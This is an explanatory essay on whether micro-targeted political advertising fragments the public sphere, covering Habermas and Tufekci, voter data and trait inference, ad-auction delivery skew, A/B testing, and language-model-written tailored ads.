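# Micro-targeted persuasion and shared public opinion: does personalised online content fragment the public sphere?

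## What do public sphere, public opinion and micro-targeting mean?

Micro-targeting means using data about individuals or very small groups to choose who gets a political message or what the message says. A campaign can show one voter an advertisement about hospital waiting times and their neighbour one about immigration, and neither may ever learn what the other saw. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and others have argued that this breaks public debate into many private transactions, so that citizens can no longer form a common public opinion. Critics have raised similar worries about social media feeds, which software arranges differently for each user, and more recently about chatbots, which write a new answer for each person who asks.

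The strength of the argument against micro-targeting depends partly on the evidence and partly on what its terms mean, and people use those terms loosely. "Public opinion" usually means the latest poll results, but critics of micro-targeting mostly use it in a more demanding sense. Two people could agree on every fact about online advertising and still disagree about the damage it does, because they have different ideas of what a public is.

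### The public sphere

The term "public sphere", as it is used today, goes back to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who published a book on the subject in 1962. Habermas (1974) defined it in an encyclopedia article, *The Public Sphere*, as a realm of social life that is open to all citizens and in which "something approaching public opinion" can form. Part of it forms whenever private people get together and talk freely about matters of general interest. In a large country, they need newspapers, radio and television to do so. The state is outside the public sphere, and its actions are the main thing people there discuss and criticise.

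Habermas (1989), in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, the English translation of his 1962 book, traced the public sphere to the coffee houses and salons of Britain and France in the late seventeenth and the eighteenth centuries, and to similar societies in Germany. The people who met there set rank aside, at least in their manners, so that a good argument could in principle prevail over a speaker's rank. They discussed questions of art, literature and philosophy that church and court had previously decided for everyone. They also saw themselves as part of a larger public, which anyone with enough property and schooling could join by buying books or theatre tickets.

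By 1709, when the *Tatler* first appeared, London had so many coffee-house circles that only a journal could keep them in contact. Readers discussed the articles over coffee and wrote letters to the editor, which they posted through the jaws of a lion's head on the west side of Button's Coffee House. The editor published a selection each week, so a reader who disagreed with an essay could hope to answer it in front of the people who had read it.

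Habermas described both a practice and an ideal. Few people took part in the practice, since at the start of the eighteenth century more than half of the British population lived close to subsistence, and most ordinary people could neither read the journals nor afford them. Habermas granted that nobody had "actually realized in earnest" the idea of a public of equals in the coffee houses, but he thought the idea still had consequences because people could now hold institutions to it. One can use the ideal as a standard without believing that people ever lived up to it. Apart from this history, the term "public sphere" means the places and media in which citizens discuss common affairs where others can hear and reply.

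### Two senses of public opinion

Public opinion can mean the sum of people's private answers. If a polling firm rings a thousand people and 54 per cent say they support a new tax, that figure is public opinion in this first sense, even if none of them had discussed the tax or thought about it before the call. In the second sense, public opinion is a view that people reach by arguing in the open, where they hear objections and may change their minds. Habermas reserved the term for this second sense. He called prejudices, habits and inherited values "mere opinions", which can persist for centuries without discussion. He complained that opinion researchers had stretched the concept until a private wish for a car or a refrigerator counted as public opinion, provided that it mattered to the government.

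A poll can count private views correctly in a society whose members are badly wrong about what others think. The political scientist Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent believed that most whites in their own area favoured it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance and disagree about its cause. Many of them blame an individual bias, in which people find it comfortable to suppose that others think alike. Other accounts, especially of the last years of the Soviet bloc, stress that people had few chances to speak openly.

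Habermas borrowed a test for the second sense from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who contrasted a "public" with a "mass". In a public, roughly as many people express opinions as receive them, and anyone can "answer back" at once and with some effect. Its members can also act on the opinion they reach, even against the authorities, who do not control the discussion. In a mass, a few people speak through the media and everyone else receives impressions. Mills was writing about the newspapers and broadcasters of the mid-twentieth century, so by his test political television was a poor public sphere even before micro-targeting. This matters for judging micro-targeting because it mostly displaces television spots and leaflets, and rarely face-to-face discussion.

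Micro-targeting could therefore leave public opinion in the polling sense intact, because pollsters can count voters' views regardless of how voters formed them. Tufekci's worry concerns the other sense, the opinion that people form in front of each other.

### Can a public govern?

Long before the internet, people disagreed about whether such an opinion had ever played much part in governing. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that democratic theory presupposed an "omnicompetent" citizen who does not exist. Lippmann thought that everyone, including experts, is an outsider on nearly every question, without the time or information to judge it. He wanted bureaus of specialists, modelled on the Census Bureau, to give officials an accurate picture of the world but take no part in decisions. The public would step in occasionally,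 mainly at elections, to support or reject the people in charge.

The philosopher John Dewey reviewed both books favourably and then gave his answer in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted a good deal of the diagnosis, but suspected that Lippmann was attacking a theory of democracy that no practising democrat had held, and he hoped to restore a public of people who deal with each other face to face. Textbooks call this the Lippmann–Dewey debate. *The "Lippmann-Dewey Debate" and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* (Schudson, 2008) shows that the name is misleading, because Lippmann never replied, and scholars of the 1980s and 1990s made the exchange into a debate and cast him as an enemy of democracy. Schudson thinks Lippmann believed firmly in representative government and idealised experts, much as Dewey idealised small-town democrats.

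A reader who sides with Lippmann has less to fear from micro-targeting because, in his view, there was never much self-government by discussion to destroy. That reader's main concern is whether voters can still say yes or no on a fair basis. For a follower of Dewey, shared discussion is a large part of what makes a democracy, so losing it would be serious even if every election came out the same.

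Edward Bernays, one of the founders of the public relations trade, was not troubled by either worry. His 1947 essay *The Engineering of Consent* used its title phrase to mean winning public support for a cause methodically and after thorough study, as a civil engineer builds a bridge. The engineer of consent was to work out his budget, master the subject, set his objectives and study the public before trying to persuade anyone. He had to learn, for example, whether people got their ideas from bartenders, letter carriers, the comic strip *Little Orphan Annie* or the editorial page of the *New York Times*. Bernays called this "the very essence of the democratic process", since in a free country anyone may try to persuade. He conceded that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully, and he thought that leaders often could not wait for the people to understand an issue.

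Habermas used Bernays's phrase as a criticism. An ordinary advertisement is openly meant to sell something. He argued that the public relations adviser instead presents a client's private interest as everybody's interest, so that readers believe they are freely making up their minds as citizens when they are responding to a staged event. The resulting consent looks like public opinion in the second sense, but it lacks the argument needed to qualify as such.

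Bernays was a forerunner of today's campaign data analysts because he was interested in how the audience thinks. Unlike them, he studied groups and worked through their leaders, and he relied mainly on news, which everyone, including opponents, could read.

### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chwe, who works in game theory (the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide), made this idea the centre of his book. Common knowledge matters most when each person wants to act only if others act too, as with a demonstration, where few people want to be the only participant.

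Suppose a council plans a road through the gardens of two neighbours, Ana and Ben. Each is willing to speak against it at the next meeting, but only if the other does too. An official writes to them separately about the plan, so both know about it, but neither knows whether the other got a letter. Ana stays at home because, if Ben did not get one, he will not come and she would have to speak alone. Ben stays at home for the same reason.

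Now suppose the postman tells Ana, in confidence, that Ben got a letter too. She now knows that Ben knows about the plan. But Ben does not know that she has heard of it, so he will still stay at home, and Ana, who can work this out, will stay at home too. If someone then privately told Ben about Ana's letter, he would know that she knows, but she would not know that he had been told. If the official had instead written one letter to "Ana and Ben", or announced the plan in a room where they could see each other, each would have known that the other knew, that the other knew this, and so on. Email has the same difference between "cc", which shows each recipient who else got the message, and "bcc", which hides it.

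Nobody actually thinks through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". People seem to see that something happened in the open and treat the whole chain as given. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested how people judge common knowledge, using short stories about two characters who both learn of an event, such as a car crash. When the characters had watched the event together, 63 per cent of participants thought it justified to credit them with beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth, compared with 23 per cent when one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge. People therefore make mistakes in both directions: some participants did not accept the chain in the first case, and some accepted it in the second.

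Broadcasting creates common knowledge on a large scale. Apple introduced the Macintosh computer in January 1984 with a commercial during the Super Bowl, the American football final. The machine could not easily exchange data with other makes of computer, so buying one made sense only if many other people did. Viewers learned about the computer and, as Chwe points out, also learned that a vast number of other people had just heard about it.

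Governments have used the same logic in reverse. When Egypt's president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, people rioted. Later the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Any customer might notice a smaller loaf, but would not know how many others had.

Some field evidence suggests that the setting can change attitudes as well as actions. Chwe describes a study by Arias of a radio soap opera about violence against women. People who heard it at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude, but it had an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Chwe attributes this to common knowledge. However, people who know that their neighbours heard the same programme can also discuss it afterwards, and the comparison does not rule out that these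 discussions caused the effect.

A public sphere in Habermas's sense needs both common knowledge and the chance to reply. A Super Bowl commercial produces a great deal of common knowledge but gives the viewer at home almost no chance to reply.

### Segmentation, targeting, ranking and generation

Discussions of "personalised" politics tend to run together four practices that differ in who does the choosing and in what other people can see.

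Broad segmentation divides the electorate into a few large categories. A campaign that wants to reach "soccer moms", the American label for suburban mothers of school-age children, makes one advertisement about schools and buys time during programmes that many of them watch. Many other people also see it, including the opposing candidate's staff.

Micro-targeting starts from records about particular people. For example, a campaign might use its data to pick out four thousand parents who are likely to be angry about a school closure, and pay a platform to show an advertisement only to them. If it also rewrites the advertisement to suit the recipient, it is tailoring. A campaign can target without tailoring by sending the same text to everyone it selects, and research on whether tailoring persuades is separate from research on who gets targeted.

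In a ranked feed, the platform's software orders existing posts by what it predicts each user will look at, and nobody need be trying to persuade anyone. The selection is unique to each user, so two neighbours may see quite different posts about the school, but other people can often find each post and comment on it.

A chatbot writes its text in response to a user's question. The exact wording may be new, and perhaps only the user and the company that runs the system have a copy. The user can argue with the chatbot at length, but no third person hears the argument.

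These practices can overlap, as when a campaign uses a language model to write hundreds of versions of a targeted advertisement. But evidence about one practice is weak evidence about another. For example, differences between two people's feeds are no reason to think that tailored advertisements work.

### The same attack by television and by telephone

During the 1996 Republican presidential primary, a firm hired by Bob Dole's campaign made more than ten thousand calls to Iowa voters. The callers associated themselves with "Iowa Farm Families" and attacked the flat tax that Dole's rival Steve Forbes proposed. When critics objected, a Dole spokesperson said the calls amounted to "messages that have mirrored our television commercials".

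Even if the television commercials and the phone calls had the same content, the commercials were easier to answer and discuss. Forbes's staff could watch a commercial on the evening it ran and buy time on the same station to respond. A reporter could check its claims about the tax. Viewers could not answer the commercial itself, but they could bring it up at work the next day and expect colleagues to know what they meant. A voter who took one of the calls could argue only with the caller, and nobody else would hear. Forbes could not rebut an attack he had not heard of, and once he had, a televised rebuttal would also have spread the charge to people who had never been called. Chwe observes that each person who answered the phone had little idea whether anyone else had received such a call. That would have been just as true if the commercials had reached fewer people than the calls did.

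## How is a political message fitted to one person?

Before a campaign shows two neighbours different advertisements, it has to know or guess something about each of them. It gathers records, infers what the records leave out, turns its guesses into scores and picks an audience. The platform then decides which members of that audience see the advertisement, and the campaign measures the response and adjusts. The platform's decision can also change the audience a good deal, sometimes without the campaign noticing, though people who worry about micro-targeting mostly think about the campaign's guesses.

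### Records of voters and of users

Campaigns in the United States usually start with the voter file, the list of registered voters that each state keeps. It contains voters' names and addresses and the elections they voted in, but never whom they voted for. Some states, such as North Carolina, also publish each voter's registered party. The Federal Election Commission publishes the names of people who have given a campaign $200 or more. Commercial data brokers sell further details, such as estimated income or home ownership, which a campaign can match to the voter file by name and address. The campaign then adds data from its own canvassers, donation pages and sign-up forms.

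Platforms hold records of their users' behaviour. According to *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), Facebook did not disclose how it inferred its users' political interests, but probably used their profiles, the pages they liked, their friends' attributes and their activity elsewhere online. It tracks activity on other websites partly through the "pixel", code that a site's owner installs to report visitors' actions, such as purchases, to Facebook. Facebook says that it does not sell these records to advertisers. A campaign pays to have its advertisement shown to people selected using the records, without needing to see the records itself.

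### Inferring what people have not disclosed

Often no record contains what a campaign most wants to know, such as which party a voter prefers in a state without party registration. The campaign or platform then takes a group of people for whom it has this information, looks for patterns that link it to other data about them, and uses those patterns to estimate it for everyone else.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known demonstration. It used data on 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook application that offered psychological tests. The researchers made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things that users could "Like", such as bands, films and products, and entered a 1 wherever a volunteer had liked something. Only about 0.3 per cent of the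 cells contained a 1. They used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to compress the columns into 100 components, each of which captured a pattern of Likes that tended to occur together. They then used regression to relate the components to a trait in nine-tenths of the volunteers and checked the predictions on the other tenth, repeating this ten times so that each tenth served once as the test.

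Most of the useful clues were weak. Fewer than 5 per cent of users the study labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely on popular items such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*, each shifting the odds a little. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason.

The abstract reports that the model distinguished gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases", African Americans from white Americans in 95 per cent and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent. These figures are values of the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a model ranks people, though they could easily be mistaken for the share of people the model labelled correctly. For one gay man and one heterosexual man drawn at random from the sample, the model has an 88 per cent chance of giving the gay man the higher score. Random guessing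 would rank 50 per cent of such pairs correctly.

Ranking a pair is easier than labelling a single person, because the pair is known to contain one Democrat and one Republican. If there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, an AUC of 85 per cent means that the best cut-off puts about 77 per cent of people in the right party.

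Tufekci has written that models built on Likes could match personality tests. The study by Kosinski and colleagues supports this for one personality trait out of five, openness to experience. Predicted and measured scores for openness correlated at 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the same people took the questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at 0.50, so the Likes were nearly as informative as the test. But 0.50 is low for a repeated test, and the questionnaire had only 20 items. For the other four traits, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was roughly half the correlation between repeated tests.

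Later research has found similar, moderate accuracy. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations between social media traces and personality ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans to predict their incomes, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding demographic data raised the correlation to at most 0.49. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in income, which is useful for targeting a million advertisements but a poor basis for judging any one recipient.

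### Why most of the people flagged may lack the trait

A model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it picks out, if the trait is rare. Suppose a campaign wants to reach voters who care a great deal about animal welfare, and that 10 per cent of voters do. Its model catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else. With bell-shaped scores, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, the figure that Kosinski and colleagues reported for sexual orientation in men. The campaign runs the model on 10,000 voters:

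| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Lack the trait | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,600 voters flagged, 800, or 31 per cent, have the trait. The other 1,800 do not. They outnumber the 800 because the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of voters without the trait, and there are nine times as many of those voters as there are voters with it. In the 2013 study, only 4.3 per cent of the men counted as gay, so with the same error rates about 15 per cent of the men flagged as gay would be gay.

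The campaign may still be pleased with the result, because it can reach 80 per cent of the voters it wants by contacting 26 per cent of the electorate. A voter with no interest in animal welfare loses little by seeing an advertisement about it. Errors matter more to voters when the trait is one they would rather keep private, or when a wrong guess means they miss a message they would have wanted. In this example the campaign is wrong about more than two-thirds of the people it contacts, so it does not know each recipient intimately.

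### Scores, and the difference a message makes

Campaigns usually summarise their predictions about each voter in a few numbers. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign used scores from 0 to 100, one of which estimated how likely a person was to vote. A strong supporter with a turnout score of 40 might get a reminder to vote, but the same reminder would be wasted on a supporter with a score of 98.

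A turnout or support score predicts what a person will do. The campaign also wants to know what its message will change, which is a separate quantity called uplift. For a person with traits x, it is the probability of the desired behaviour if the person gets the message, minus the probability if they do not:

uplift(x) = P(votes for us | message, x) − P(votes for us | no message, x)

A campaign has money to contact only one of three voters. The first has a 95 per cent chance of voting for the candidate with or without the message, so the uplift is zero. The second has a 50 per cent chance either way, so the uplift is also zero, even though a strategist would probably call this person a swing voter. The message would raise the third voter's chance from 30 to 36 per cent, an uplift of six percentage points. A model that predicts the vote ranks the third voter last, but the campaign should contact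 that person. Uplift can also be negative, for instance if a reminder about the election brings out somebody who then votes for the other side.

Uplift is much harder to estimate than how someone will vote. A pollster can ask people how they intend to vote and check a model against their answers. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the message, so the campaign has to run an experiment. It sends the message to a random half of a sample, surveys both halves afterwards, and looks for traits associated with a larger difference between the two halves. The model's estimate for one voter is therefore the average difference among people with similar recorded traits, and two people with identical records may react in opposite ways.

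### Lists, website visitors and lookalikes

Once a campaign has chosen which voters to target, it has to find them on a platform. The most direct way is to upload a customer list. In 2019, Facebook accepted up to 15 kinds of personal detail in these lists, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. Facebook compares the details with its own database, and the campaign can then advertise to the users who match. The campaign can therefore use its voter file and scores on the platform, except for voters who have no account or registered with different details.

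A website audience consists of people who have visited the campaign's site and whom the platform recognises through the pixel. The campaign might use it to reach people who opened the donation page and left without giving. For a lookalike audience, the campaign supplies a list of people, such as past donors, and asks the platform to find other users who resemble them. The platform decides what counts as resemblance, and the campaign may never find out whether it was age, taste in music or a pattern that has no simple description.

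In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recorded how common each method was in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Of the political advertisements that their comparison group saw on Facebook, 54 per cent used customer lists, 25 per cent website audiences and 20 per cent lookalikes. A single advertisement could combine several methods. Altogether, 62 per cent were list-targeted, meaning the advertiser supplied user data to target them.

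Advertisers can also choose from categories that the platform has inferred. In 2019 Facebook offered one called "Likely engagement with US political content (Liberal)" and a conservative counterpart. A small campaign without a voter file could use these, but it would have to trust Facebook's guess.

### The auction

Choosing an audience only makes people eligible to see an advertisement. Each time a user opens the app, many advertisers may be competing for the same space, and the platform chooses among them by automatic auction. According to Facebook's own account, quoted in the trade publication Social Media Today, the result depends on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, and the quality of the advertisement, which Facebook judges partly from how many people hide or report it. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula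 as the bid times the estimated action rate, plus relevance and quality.

Suppose a campaign offers $2 for a click, a shoe shop offers $1, and their advertisements are of equal quality. The platform estimates that Carla has a 3 per cent chance of clicking on the campaign's advertisement and a 4 per cent chance of clicking on the shop's. The campaign's bid is therefore worth 6 cents and the shop's 4 cents, so Carla sees the campaign's advertisement. Dan is as likely as Carla to click on the shop's advertisement, but has only a 1 per cent chance of clicking on the campaign's. The campaign's bid for him is worth 2 cents, so he sees the shop's advertisement. The campaign targeted both people, but it would have to offer more than $4 a click to reach Dan.

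The estimates come from machine-learning models that have grown a great deal since the first studies of Facebook Likes. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now makes its estimates. One model condenses a sequence of thousands of a user's past actions, such as views, clicks and purchases, into a set of numbers that Meta stores. When the user opens the app, a faster model combines those numbers with the user's latest activity and with each candidate advertisement, and ranks thousands of advertisements within milliseconds. Meta credits this and related changes with 6 per cent more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) on Instagram and 3 per cent more on Facebook.

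A system like this does not need to label anyone a Democrat or an extravert, because it predicts the response directly. It can still pick up political leaning from a person's past actions if that helps the prediction. Meta (2025) describes advertising in general, so the gains it reports do not show how well the models predict responses to political messages. It also notes that clicks and conversions are very rare among the billions of daily interactions from which its models learn.

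### Delivery that favours people who already agree

Since the auction favours advertisements that people are predicted to respond to, a political advertisement should tend to reach people who already like its message. Ali and colleagues tested this in 2019 by running political advertisements on Facebook, which told advertisers where their viewers lived but not which party they favoured. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences of registered Democrats from one half of the state and registered Republicans from the other, in numbers as equal as Facebook's estimates allowed. A viewer's location then revealed their party. The researchers also built audiences with the two halves swapped, to cancel out regional differences.

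The researchers ran three advertisements to these audiences at the same time, with the same budget and the same goal of getting clicks. One came from the campaign of Bernie Sanders, a candidate for the Democratic nomination, one came from Donald Trump's campaign, and a neutral one encouraged people to vote. The researchers had asked for a balanced audience each time, but Democrats made up about 69 per cent of the people who saw the Sanders advertisement, 39 per cent of those who saw Trump's and 47 per cent of those who saw the neutral one.

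This could have happened because Democrats clicked on the Sanders advertisement early on and Facebook then looked for more people like them. To test that explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with three copies of a plain advertisement about registering to vote. All three looked identical to users and linked to the same government page. When Facebook's software inspected the links, however, the researchers' server sent it the text of Trump's website for one copy, Sanders's for another and a neutral site for the third. Delivery still leaned the way the hidden text would suggest, so Facebook was predicting from the content before it had any difference in reactions to learn from. Reaching a given number of conservatives cost up to one and a half times as much when Facebook associated the advertisement with Sanders as with Trump.

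Reaching the other side also cost more when the researchers targeted it deliberately and asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible. Over seven days, on the same budget, Trump's advertisement reached 21,792 people in a conservative audience and the Sanders advertisement reached 17,964. Showing the Sanders advertisement to liberals cost $21 per thousand people, compared with over $40 for Trump's. A campaign can still reach its opponents' supporters, but it has to pay more, which will be harder for a poor campaign than a rich one.

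The researchers found no significant skew when they used lists of political donors instead of registered voters. They suspected that Facebook had too little information about those users, but could not check. The skew also tended to be smaller in larger audiences. The researchers spent about $13,700 and could observe only their own advertisements, so the percentages are not estimates for real campaigns. Meta has also rebuilt its delivery system since the study.

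A study of actual campaigns in the 2024 European Parliament elections points in a similar direction, though it concerns gender. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, collected more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisements and compared the audiences of those not targeted by gender. Populist parties' advertisements reached a more male audience than other parties' did, after allowing for content, timing, country and age targeting. The abstract describes this as a 6-point higher male share, but the analysis measures men's share of the views minus women's, so 6 points means about three more men in every hundred viewers. The researchers could not run the same advertisement under two parties' names, so unmeasured features of the advertisements may explain part of this small gap.

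Ali and colleagues conclude that banning narrow audiences may not prevent micro-targeting. When an advertiser targets a whole state, the platform has more people to choose from and may pick much the same sympathetic group that the campaign would have chosen. This has become more relevant as advertisers hand more of the work to platforms. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, wrote in 2026 that Meta's advertising was no longer "an open, manual optimization environment".

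### Testing versions against each other

Campaigns also choose the message itself by experiment. In an A/B test, they show different versions to people at random and keep the one that gets the best response. *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (Siroker, 2010) describes a test from December 2007, when Siroker was director of analytics for Obama's first presidential campaign. To get more website visitors to leave an email address, the campaign combined four buttons with six pictures or videos, making 24 versions of the page. About 13,000 people saw each version.

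On the original page, 8.26 per cent of visitors signed up. On the best version, which had a family photograph and a button marked "Learn More", 11.6 per cent did, a relative increase of about 40 per cent, or 3.3 extra sign-ups per hundred visitors. With 13,000 people per version, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The staff had strongly favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every photograph.

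The $60 million in the title is much less certain. Siroker assumed that the advantage lasted for the rest of the campaign, calculated that it brought in 2.88 million additional email addresses, and multiplied that number by the average donation of $21 per address. People who signed up only because of a better photograph may well have given less than those who would have signed up anyway. Siroker later founded a company that sells testing software, and his article advertises it.

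This test found one page to show to everybody. To tailor the page to each visitor, the campaign would have needed to learn whether different versions worked best for different people, which takes far more data. Suppose about half of voters support a measure, and a campaign wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a message that adds two percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 20,000 people, half of whom get the message. To detect that the message adds two points more among parents than among an equally large group of other voters, it needs about 80,000. Each further division of the electorate makes the groups smaller and the estimates noisier, so a campaign can easily mistake chance variation for a real difference between groups.

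Testing advertisements on a platform is also difficult because the platform does not choose at random who sees each one. If a campaign runs two advertisements to the same audience, the platform may show one mostly to young women and the other mostly to retired men. The advertisement with more clicks may be better worded, or it may have been shown to more responsive people. For a fair comparison, the campaign has to assign people to groups at random beforehand and keep the platform from selecting who sees the advertisement within each group.

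### A separate text for each person

Until recently, the time and expense of writing limited how far campaigns could tailor their messages. If a copywriter needs twenty minutes to adapt an advertisement about a school closure to one parent, adapting it to four thousand parents would take more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. A campaign would sensibly write three or four versions and sort the parents into groups. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can draft all four thousand versions quickly and at very little cost.

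Language models can write tailored messages as well as professionals do, at least in commercial advertising. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had a language model and human experts write product advertisements for people high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. The 400 participants preferred the model's version 51.1 per cent of the time and the experts' version 48.9 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both sets of advertisements were tailored, so the study did not test whether tailoring works better than a good general message, and none of the advertisements were political.

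Lower writing costs do not improve the profile the model works from. If a campaign asks for a passionate appeal to each of the 2,600 voters in the animal welfare example, 1,800 of them will get a fluent text about a cause that does not especially move them. The campaign also cannot test individual texts the way Siroker tested his pages, because only one person sees each text. It can still compare two sets of instructions by using each to write to a random half of the list and keeping the set that gets more replies. This would show which instructions worked better on average, but the staff might never have read most of the messages sent.

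## What does Tufekci argue, and how sound is the ideal behind it?

Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known argument against micro-targeting years before software could write a separate message for each voter. In *Engineering the Public*, Tufekci (2014) used the term "computational politics" to mean applying computational methods to large datasets for political outreach, persuasion and mobilisation. Her title echoes Bernays's "engineering of consent". She argued that campaigns, unlike Bernays, could now study and approach one person at a time without anyone else seeing it.

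### Six changes in campaigning

Tufekci describes six developments that matter mostly in combination. People now leave records of what they read, buy and like without meaning to tell a campaign anything. Campaigns use these records to target individuals, where they once targeted demographic groups. They use computer models to infer what the records leave out, and because outsiders cannot inspect the models, voters do not know what a campaign has inferred about them. Behavioural science helps campaigns choose appeals that work on people who are not carefully weighing arguments. Online experiments quickly show which version works best. The companies that own the data and the platforms gain political power, because campaigns depend on them and because they decide what users see.

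Fear is an example of how these fit together. A frightening advertisement may win some voters and put off others, so a campaign that broadcasts it may lose votes as well as gain them. If the campaign can tell the two groups apart, it can show the advertisement only to the voters it would win over.

But a campaign needs a very large experiment to tell the two groups apart. Tufekci wrote soon after the first striking results on Facebook Likes appeared, and she thought the models were more powerful than later studies have found.

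### Three harms

The first harm Tufekci sees is that profiling and targeting turn political communication into a private transaction. If a campaign shows an advertisement to one voter on Facebook, other people may not know it exists, so they can't correct it or discuss it with that voter.

Broadcasting used to prevent this by accident. Suppose a party wants to reach 50,000 parents and has to buy a television slot that 500,000 people watch. The party would regard the other 450,000 as waste, but they include its opponents' staff, reporters, teachers who know the schools' real budgets, and neighbours who might discuss the ad with the parents. Tufekci calls this kind of waste "beneficial inefficiency", a term she borrows from the political scientist David Karpf. Parties never wanted the extra viewers, so they will stop paying for them once they can, even if they have nothing to hide.

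The second harm is surveillance that works best when nobody notices it. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, in which guards in a central tower could see into every cell but prisoners could not tell whether they were being watched, so they would behave as if they always were. Tufekci argues that computational politics reverses this design. A campaign wants people to forget they are being watched, so that they behave as usual rather than carefully, and read the resulting message without wondering why they got it.

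The third harm concerns the coffee-house ideal of judging an argument without regard to anyone's rank, because a targeted message is chosen according to who the recipient is. Adapting an argument to the listener is not wrong in itself, and any good canvasser does it on the doorstep. But the person at the door can see this happening and ask what the canvasser has been telling the neighbours. Someone who gets a targeted advertisement does not know what the campaign knows about them, or which arguments it kept for other people.

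### Reminders for one side only

In Tufekci's most alarming scenario, a platform owner who prefers one candidate could help that candidate without persuading anyone. The owner could predict how users will vote and remind only the candidate's likely supporters that it is election day. Every reminder would be true and politically neutral. The people who got one would have no reason to complain, and the others would not know they had missed anything.

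The scenario is based on an experiment that Facebook ran with academic researchers during the 2010 US congressional elections. Robert Bond and colleagues published the results in 2012. About 60 million users saw a notice that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Of two much smaller groups, chosen at random, one saw the notice without the friends and the other saw no notice. Using public voting records, the researchers estimated that the notice with friends brought out about 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 by influencing the close friends of users who saw it. The notice without friends made no detectable difference.

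In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues reported repeating the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. They expected a smaller effect because so many others were also urging people to vote in a high-stakes election, but again found a significant increase in voting.

The direct effect in 2010 was about one extra vote for every thousand people who saw the notice. Suppose a platform has 10 million users in a state, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. It sends the notice only to the 5 million it classes as Democrats, and it is right about 77 per cent of them. An extra 3,850 Democrats and 1,150 Republicans then vote, so the Democrats gain 2,700 votes. If friends respond as strongly as in 2010 and divide between the parties in the same way, the gain rises to about 15,000. Either gain would have been enough to reverse the 2000 presidential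 result in Florida, which was decided by 537 votes, but not a result decided by 60,000.

The experiments therefore make the scenario plausible for very close elections. They are not evidence that any platform has done this, and they did not test whether tailoring works, because everyone in the main group got the same kind of notice.

Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a platform was targeting messages by users' politics. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* includes two screenshots of Google's home page from 27 October 2020, a week before the presidential election, one with a reminder to vote and one without. Two screenshots can't show whether Google chose who saw the reminder by their politics, ran a random test, or was introducing the reminder gradually.

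In a shorter piece from 2014, *Facebook and Engineering the Public*, Tufekci extended her argument to every major internet platform and to governments. That year, Facebook employees and academic collaborators had published a study in which they removed some emotional posts from users' feeds and found that the users' own language changed slightly to match. Many people objected that the users had not consented. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, no major platform is known to have admitted a similar manipulation since. Platforms may have stopped running such experiments, or only stopped publishing them.

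### Warnings from the age of direct mail

Tufekci also drew on researchers who had studied campaigns before social media mattered much. Philip Howard, in *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen* (2006), described how campaigns used databases to decide which households to contact and which to skip. He called this political redlining, after the practice of American banks refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods. A household that rarely votes gets no visit, so it hears less about the election and has even less reason to vote next time. If it doesn't vote, the campaign will take this as evidence that it was right to skip the household.

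Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields, in *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), studied direct mail from the 2004 presidential election. They focused on wedge issues, which divide a party's own supporters, as stem-cell research divided Republicans. A candidate who raises such an issue on television may attract some of the other party's voters but offend some of his own. By mail, he can raise it only with people who probably agree with him. Hillygus and Shields found that the candidates took positions on more than 75 policies in their mail, and that wedge issues were more common there than in television advertisements. Campaigns could already do this by mail, so social media did not create the practice, but it made it cheaper and harder for outsiders to see.

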